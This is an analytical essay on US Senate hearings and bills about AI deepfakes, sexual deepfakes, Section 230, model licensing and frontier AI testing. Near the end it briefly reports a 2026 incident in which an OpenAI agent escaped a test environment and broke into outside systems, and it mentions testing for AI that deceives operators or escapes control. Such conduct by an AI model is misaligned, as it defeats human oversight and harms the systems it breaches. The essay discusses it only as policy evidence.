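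These counts probably miss deepfakes used in private phone calls or neighborhood group chats, because researchers find the ones that spread in public. Colman predicted fake live calls, perhaps in the voice of a voter's spouse or boss, and Blumenthal worried about small races where no local reporter would expose a fake. The 2024 studies are strong evidence that deepfakes did not spread in large numbers on the big platforms, but much weaker evidence about fake calls and small races.

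Before the 2026 midterms, politicians openly released some of the most prominent deepfakes. In October 2025, the Senate Republicans' campaign committee released a video, with a small AI label, of a fake Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader, speaking words the real Schumer had given a news outlet about the government shutdown. The next month, Mike Collins, a Republican running for Senate in Georgia, released one of a fake Jon Ossoff saying he had only seen a farm on Instagram. Blumenthal had predicted that deepfakes would arrive as political ads, and that prediction looks more accurate now than it did in 2024. But the midterms ended only a month ago, and two videos are not enough to establish how common deepfakes were or whether they changed any votes.

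### Hawley turns to sexual deepfakes

Josh Hawley spent his questions on sexual deepfakes. He described a tenth-grader in Westfield, New Jersey, whose male classmates had used a cheap "nudification" app to make sexual images of her and her friends, and asked whether a flood of such material was coming. Colman replied, "We were at that point 6 months ago," and cited figures that 98 percent of deepfakes were pornographic and 99 percent of the people targeted were women. Those estimates came from a count of online videos, so they offer little evidence about audio fakes like Kramer's. No one at the hearing gave comparable figures for elections.

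Colman wanted platforms to scan uploads for AI-generated media, as they already did for child sexual abuse material and copyrighted songs. Gupta answered that this could not work inside end-to-end encrypted apps such as WhatsApp, where the company cannot see the images. Hawley doubted that scanning duties would be enough, because the platforms were full of real abuse material despite their existing obligations. He wanted ordinary people to be able to sue companies that produce or host sexual deepfakes. He said Instagram would "adopt all kinds of new technology" if it feared a billion-dollar verdict.

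Congress has done more about sexual deepfakes than about election deepfakes. The Take It Down Act, which became law in May 2025, makes it a crime to publish sexual images of people without their consent, including AI-made ones, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. In January 2026 the Senate also passed the DEFIANCE Act, which would let victims sue people who make or share sexual deepfakes of them. The bill covers only part of what Hawley asked for, because it would let the girl in Westfield sue her classmates but probably not the platform where they posted the pictures.

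### The election bill and the courts

Klobuchar and Hawley's Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act would ban people from knowingly distributing materially deceptive AI-generated audio or video of a federal candidate to influence an election or raise money. The candidate could sue for damages and ask a court to stop the distribution. The bill exempts satire, parody, and news coverage that makes clear the material's authenticity is in doubt. The bill would probably have covered Kramer's call, because Biden was a federal candidate whether or not he was on New Hampshire's ballot.

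Klobuchar argued at the hearing that labels were not enough for the worst fakes, because voters might miss the labels. The Rules Committee approved the bill 9 to 2 in May 2024, but Republican opposition kept it from passing the Senate. Klobuchar and Hawley reintroduced it in 2025, and it has not become law.

States have passed their own laws on election deepfakes without waiting for Congress. According to Klobuchar, eleven had such laws by the time of the hearing; more than two dozen do now. A judge has struck down two of California's. Christopher Kohls, who had made a parody Harris ad with a cloned voice, challenged a law that let recipients of deceptive election content sue and required parody to carry a prominent label. In October 2024 Judge John Mendez blocked most of it, calling it "a hammer instead of a scalpel", and in August 2025 he struck it down under the First Amendment. He also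 struck down a companion law that required large platforms to remove or label election deepfakes, ruling that it conflicted with Section 230.

The federal bill could still survive in court despite those rulings. It restricts less speech than California did because it does not require labels on parody and lets only the candidate sue. Section 230 would not override it in the same way, because Congress can make exceptions to its own law. But a judge would still have to consider whether the government could meet the same need with a less restrictive measure, such as a quick public correction like New Hampshire's.

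Colman had praised Minnesota's law, which makes some election deepfakes a crime. Kohls challenged that law too, joined by a state legislator, and in January 2025 a federal judge refused to block it. The judge found that Kohls's labeled parodies were not at risk of prosecution and that the legislator had waited too long to ask for urgent relief. The findings left open whether the law is constitutional, and X, Elon Musk's social media company, filed its own challenge in April 2025.

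### The NO FAKES Act

Blumenthal also endorsed the NO FAKES Act, sponsored by Chris Coons and Marsha Blackburn, which has since gone further in the Senate. The bill would give every American an intellectual property right in their own voice and likeness, and is not specific to elections. It draws on a 2024 Tennessee law that also protects recording artists. The sponsors introduced a revised version in May 2026 with the recording industry's endorsement (Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn, *Blackburn, Coons, Salazar, Dean, Colleagues Introduce Revised Version of NO FAKES Act*, 2026).

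The Senate Judiciary Committee advanced the bill on June 18. According to Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026), platforms would have to remove deepfakes that the person shown had not licensed, and could owe up to $750,000 per work if they made no good-faith effort to remove them. The bill would also ban products designed primarily to make unauthorized deepfakes. It exempts parody, news and documentaries, and would let people contest mistaken removals.

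The committee approved the bill, but Ted Cruz, Mike Lee, Eric Schmitt and Alex Padilla raised concerns, mostly about free speech. *Blackburn, Coons Bipartisan Bill to Protect Individuals and Creators from Deepfakes* (2026), from the Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn, described the vote as unanimous, but it was a voice vote, which does not record how each senator voted. NetChoice, a technology trade group, argued that the penalties would push platforms to remove lawful content, while YouTube and TikTok supported the bill.

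NetChoice's objection is serious because a platform could owe a large sum for leaving up an illegal deepfake but loses very little by wrongly deleting a parody. The right to contest a removal helps, but in the last week of a campaign, a candidate's critic may not get a video restored in time to matter.

On September 30, Blackburn tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, which any senator can block, and Cruz objected. Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026), drawing on Politico's report, confirms that this was the same NO FAKES Act. Cruz asked whether it might cover satire from sites like *The Onion* or the AI-generated videos that Trump shares. The parody exemption is meant to protect satire like *The Onion*'s, but how it would apply to a president's posts that mix mockery with apparent fact is less clear.

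Coons answered that the bill had already been through hearings, technical review and markups, and called it "the most baked, ready-to-go AI-related bill there is". Cruz offered to keep working on it with Blackburn. His objection blocked only the shortcut, so Senate leaders could still bring the bill up for an ordinary vote before this Congress ends in January 2027.

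## How did Blumenthal get from these harms to an AI regulator, and does the argument hold?

Blumenthal's case for an AI regulator is spread across his remarks at the hearings and has four steps. AI is already doing harm. Congress acted too late on social media and should not repeat the mistake. Nobody follows rules voluntarily, so rules need enforcement. An independent body should therefore license AI models and test them before release. The first three steps are fairly strong, but the fourth does not follow from them for most of the harms witnesses described in 2024.

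### From "not science fiction" to the FDA

In April 2024 Blumenthal said the threat of political deepfakes was "happening now" and was "not science fiction", according to the Senate Judiciary Committee transcript. He had used similar words in July 2023, at a hearing largely about engineered viruses and AI beyond human control. He said then that the future was "not science fiction or fantasy" but "here and now", according to the Office of Senator Richard Blumenthal's *Blumenthal Delivers Opening Remarks at Senate Hearing on Regulating Artificial Intelligence*. Such language was accurate for the Biden robocall, but AI-designed pandemics were still a forecast.

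Blumenthal compared AI with social media at almost every hearing. In May 2023 he said that Congress had "failed to meet the moment on social media" and had to act on AI "before the threats and risks become real" (Gizmodo's *Congress Tries to Avoid a Repeat of Failing to Regulate Social Media*). Gizmodo Australia reported that at the journalism hearing he wanted Congress to "learn from our mistakes in the delay there".

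The comparison is a good argument for acting soon, but it gives little guidance on what to do. Congress's best-known decision about online services was to shield them from lawsuits through Section 230. Klobuchar made this point in April, when she said that lawmakers had treated companies that were now "humongous monopolies" as "little things in a garage". If Section 230 was the mistake, the obvious correction is to let people sue, which does not require a licensing agency.

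The third step came up during the April argument over watermarking. "I'm assuming that no one follows the rules, voluntarily," Blumenthal said, and he compared deepfakes to counterfeiting and speeding. Gupta added that police would need radar detectors. But speeding laws punish the person who misuses the technology, as Steve Kramer did in New Hampshire, while Blumenthal's other comparison, with the Food and Drug Administration, puts the duty on the manufacturer. He wanted tests to ensure models were "safe and effective, just as the FDA reviews drugs".

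The comparison with drug approval fits deepfakes poorly. A drug trial measures what happens to patients who take a medicine as directed, but a voice cloner can hurt people other than its user while working as its maker intended, and a better cloner makes fraud more convincing. A regulator would have to test for something different, for example whether the software blocks attempts to copy a voice without the speaker's consent. Ahmed said that Resemble AI already used speaker identification for this purpose, while Blumenthal noted that most voice-cloning tools did not require consent. A consent check would be a sensible safety rule, but it is much simpler than drug approval.

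### How the two hearings fit together

Blumenthal connected the January and April hearings with a claim about local elections. He said a deepfake of Biden would attract national attention, but one of a city council candidate probably would not. Where the local paper had closed or lost its staff, there might be "no one to correct the record". He therefore thought local races were in some ways at greater risk than presidential ones.

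New Hampshire, by contrast, had plenty of reporters. Scanlan testified that state and national media were "looking for something to report" before the primary and "jumped all over" the robocall, which gave officials a quick way to warn voters. The phone number Kramer spoofed also helped expose him. It belonged to a woman whose acquaintances began calling her, and she worked out what was happening and reported it to the attorney general's office.

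This makes Blumenthal's claim plausible, but nobody at the April hearing described a local race in which a fake had gone uncorrected because the newspaper had closed. His local example was Chicago's mayoral election, and Chicago has two daily newspapers. LeGeyt described a more concrete connection in January. He said that after the October 7 attacks on Israel, one broadcast network checked thousands of videos and found only 10 percent authentic and usable (TIME's *Experts Warn Congress of Dangers AI Poses to Journalism* (2024)). He did not say how many of the others involved AI, but fakes of any kind make reporting more expensive for newsrooms that are already short of staff.

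If the problem is a shortage of reporters, the direct solution is to pay for more of them, which the framework does not do. Blumenthal still has a decent reply, because a watermark that platforms check automatically works just as well in a town without a newspaper. While Klobuchar's election bill covers only federal candidates, a rule requiring AI companies to mark their output would also apply to fakes of people running for city council.

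### What did the April witnesses endorse?

Blumenthal asked the April witnesses about his framework in a single question. He listed an independent oversight body with its own standards, licensing before deployment, safety testing, possible penalties and export controls. He then said, "for the sake of speed", that he assumed they would all agree that "some kind of framework like that one makes sense".

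Gupta called the framework "a good start" but wanted it to cover online platforms as well as AI developers. He said Congress could not just license AI companies "and leave it at that". Blumenthal answered that the framework already included all of Gupta's points. That was an overstatement, because the published outline calls for watermarks or similar disclosure but gives platforms no duty to look for deepfakes. Colman then raised his doubt that bad actors would comply, but he was talking about watermarking and other ways of tracing a file's origin, not licensing. Blumenthal moved on to the next senator before Ahmed or Scanlan answered.

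Ahmed recommended a program to certify watermarking products, which is different from licensing a model. He later said he wanted to hold AI developers accountable and make their tools harder to misuse. Gupta warned against China's "state-driven approach" and preferred a market-driven one, which he later called "not dissimilar" to what the senators had proposed. He also mentioned a University of Maryland survey that, as he recalled, had found 89 percent support for federal regulation.

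The witnesses broadly supported a federal role, technical defenses and punishment for malicious fakes. None of them opposed model licensing or clearly endorsed it.

### Which harms would a license reach?

The harms senators heard about in 2024 have little in common except that they involve AI, and licensing is rarely the most direct way to deal with them.

| Harm | What model licensing could add | More direct remedy |
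|---|---|---|
| AI companies train on articles without paying | Disclosure of training data | Copyright law and content licensing |
| AI answers replace visits to news sites | Very little | Copyright and antitrust law |
| A caller impersonates a candidate | Consent checks and customer records at voice-cloning companies | Election, fraud and caller ID laws |
| Fakes spread on social media | Watermarks in new AI-made media | Platform duties to check and label uploads |
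| Students make sexual deepfakes of classmates | Safeguards before an image model's release | Criminal law, removal rules and lawsuits |
| Foreign governments spread AI-made propaganda | Mandatory reports of misuse | Sanctions and removal of fake accounts |

Blumenthal himself pointed to the biggest difficulty when he said voice-cloning tools were free, online and available to everyone. Even if a regulator revokes a company's license, it cannot stop people from running models they have already downloaded.

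David Evan Harris, who had worked on election integrity and responsible AI at Meta, gave an example at the sixth "Oversight of AI" hearing, in September 2024. According to Hendrix's transcript for Tech Policy Press (2024), Harris said that Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator anyone can download, had been trained on thousands of images of child sexual abuse. Runway, which people held responsible for training it, had recently removed its copy from the model-sharing site Hugging Face, but other versions remained there. Inspecting the training data before release might have prevented this, but revoking a license afterwards would not have.

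The robocall gives some support to the case for licensing because the magician used commercial software from ElevenLabs. If the new body had classed voice cloning as high-risk, it could have required the company to block clones made without consent, though the magician could then have switched to a free tool.

Blumenthal's best reply is that he wanted the new body to do more than issue licenses. In April he said it would "establish something more than just simplistic watermarking", and he was interested in technology that could trace the people behind a fake. The body could choose a common watermark, so that platforms would not need a separate check for each company's product. It could also test deepfake detectors on recent fakes instead of leaving buyers to trust figures like Ahmed's 98 percent.

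This is a good argument for a standards agency, and the government already had the beginnings of one in the Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute. Harris urged senators to give it much more money. A standards agency would need some power to make developers use its watermark, but Congress could provide that with an ordinary legal requirement and fines, without making anyone apply for permission to release a model.

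### Would licensing protect the largest companies?

Jarvis's objection that only large companies could afford content licenses applies at least as strongly to model licensing. In written testimony published by the Senate Judiciary Committee, he warned against "entrenching incumbent interests through regulatory capture". Microsoft can easily pay for audits and compliance staff, but a volunteer project may not have a legal entity that could apply for a license.

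In his September 2023 opening statement, Blumenthal called for regulation "that permits and encourages innovation and new businesses" (Office of Senator Richard Blumenthal's *Blumenthal Delivers Opening Statement at Hearing on Legislating Artificial Intelligence*), but he did not explain how licensing would achieve this. A year later, former OpenAI researcher William Saunders more usefully suggested testing AI systems for dangerous capabilities and adding requirements only once a system had them, which would leave most small developers alone.

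But it would probably also leave most makers of deepfake tools alone. Requiring licenses for voice-cloning startups would burden the small companies that Jarvis wanted to protect, while exempting them would miss the harm that Blumenthal described in April. The sensible compromise is to give voice-cloning services a short list of duties, such as consent checks and watermarks, and reserve licensing for the most powerful models. The April hearing supports those duties but does little to support the licenses.

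### Section 230 and the question of who should pay

Blumenthal and Hawley also wanted to use lawsuits. Their No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act would have removed online services' liability shield for claims and criminal charges involving their own use or provision of generative AI. It would not have created a new offense or a new right to compensation, so someone suing over a chatbot's false statement would still have had to prove defamation.

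Blumenthal believed that Section 230 did not cover AI, and he wanted the bill to make that explicit. In April he also presented the bill as a way to hold social media companies accountable for election deepfakes, which overstated its reach. A site that hosts a fake made with another company's software has not necessarily used or provided any AI itself, so Section 230 would probably still protect it. Blumenthal spent several minutes asking whether platforms knew, or should have known, that con artists were using them, but the answer would not help a victim whose lawsuit Section 230 had already blocked.

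Jarvis, by contrast, thought liability should fall on the application or the user, not the AI model, according to Akin Gump's summary of his answers. In his written testimony, he similarly blamed human misuse when discussing a lawyer who had filed false case citations from a chatbot. But when Blumenthal asked about a company like Meta using AI to create defamatory content, Jarvis said that Meta would be liable as the creator. Their disagreement was therefore about whether the maker of an AI tool should be liable for what its customers do with it.

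Jarvis's rule is fair when the victim can find the user and the user can pay. It helps much less when the user is anonymous or overseas, or refuses to pay, as Kramer did with his federal fine. Making developers liable would give them a reason to build in safeguards, but a victim would still need to show that the developer had broken some legal duty.

Senator John Kennedy asked the September witnesses what good licensing would do and why existing injury and contract law was not enough. Harris compared an AI license to a doctor's or lawyer's, which the holder can lose for breaking a professional code. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, answered that the law did not clearly divide responsibility among the companies involved in an AI product, and that liability for cybersecurity failures was not an encouraging precedent. Her answer suggests that removing Section 230 protection would not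 have been enough on its own.

Hawley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent in December 2023, but Ted Cruz blocked it (Office of Senator Josh Hawley's *Hawley Calls Out Big Tech Greed, Defends Americans’ Right to Protect Themselves*). It lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

### From deepfakes to superintelligence

By the September 2024 hearing, Blumenthal was using deepfakes to introduce a much larger danger. He began with election interference, sexual images of schoolchildren and voice-cloning scams, and called them "a preview" of what would happen without enforceable rules. He then turned to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI roughly as capable as a human, which he said was "very far from science fiction". He cited a prediction that it was one to three years away. Toner had said, more carefully, that many people at the leading companies thought they might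 build AGI in 10 or 20 years, and that some thought it could take as little as one to three.

The former insiders gave Blumenthal better evidence for mandatory testing than he had heard in January or April. Toner cited public reports that Microsoft had released GPT-4 to tens of thousands of users in India without approval from a safety board it shared with OpenAI. Saunders said that OpenAI often chose a release date first and then decided how much safety work to do. In both accounts, commercial pressure weakened the kind of check that a license could require. Harris and Saunders also gave the framework the clear support that was missing in April. Harris said he would have recommended licensing and registration even if he had never read the framework, and Saunders endorsed an independent oversight body.

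Harris argued that people worried about present harms and people worried about human extinction wanted nearly the same policies, including licensing, liability and ways to trace AI-made content. Blumenthal agreed, saying that the date of AGI was not that important because "right now we're seeing some of the abuses". Present abuses are a sound reason to act quickly, but the two groups agree less than it seems. Testing whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon doesn't show whether a voice-cloning app checks for consent. The two jobs need different experts, tests and rules about which companies are covered.

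In September 2025, two months after proposing their bill on copyright and personal data, Blumenthal and Hawley introduced one that dealt almost entirely with the larger dangers. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* would create an Energy Department program to test AI systems whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations. That threshold is meant for the most advanced models and is far above what a voice cloner needs. Developers would have to take part and, if the department asked, hand over their code, training data and model. Anyone who released a covered system without complying would face a fine of at least $1 million a day.

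The program would look for AI that escapes human control, deceives its operators, helps foreign adversaries or terrorists, or threatens critical infrastructure. The bill also lists serious damage to civil liberties, competition and labor markets, but it does not mention deepfakes, elections or copyright. The training-data provision would not help publishers, because developers would show the data to the Energy Department, not to publishers.

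The bill, which has not become law, also does not require licensing. A developer must cooperate with the tests but does not have to pass them, so a company could receive an alarming report and still release its model. Within 360 days the department would send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, which would include recommendations on licensing and could propose a new agency. The 2023 framework called for licensing, while under the 2025 bill the department would first collect evidence about what rules were needed. That approach is easier to defend, but it offers weaker protection in the meantime.

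In July 2026, one of the dangers listed in the bill occurred. An OpenAI agent escaped from a test environment and broke into several outside systems, including Hugging Face's, according to Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). The agent used two OpenAI models, one of them an internal prototype. The incident greatly strengthens Blumenthal's case for outside oversight of advanced AI, but it also shows a weakness in his bill. The ban on deployment applies only when a developer gives outsiders access to a system, so it would not have stopped OpenAI from running the prototype internally. The duty to cooperate with the government begins earlier, during training, and might have let officials examine the model first.

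Blumenthal has continued to address present harms. In 2026 the Judiciary Committee unanimously approved a bill he wrote with Hawley that would ban AI companions for minors and make chatbots disclose that they are not human. It would also expose companies to criminal charges if their chatbots are sexually explicit or push young people toward suicide or violence. He again cited social media, saying "I'm done with 'trust us'" (Office of Senator Richard Blumenthal's *Blumenthal-Authored Bipartisan Bill Protecting Children from AI Chatbots Approved*). This time he proposed direct prohibitions, which fit the harm more closely than a license would.

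Other members of Congress have since proposed their own rules for the most advanced models. Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, introduced a bill in July 2026 to set up a framework for testing them before deployment. Blumenthal does not appear to have taken a public position on Warner's bill or on the other frontier AI bills before Congress in early December 2026.
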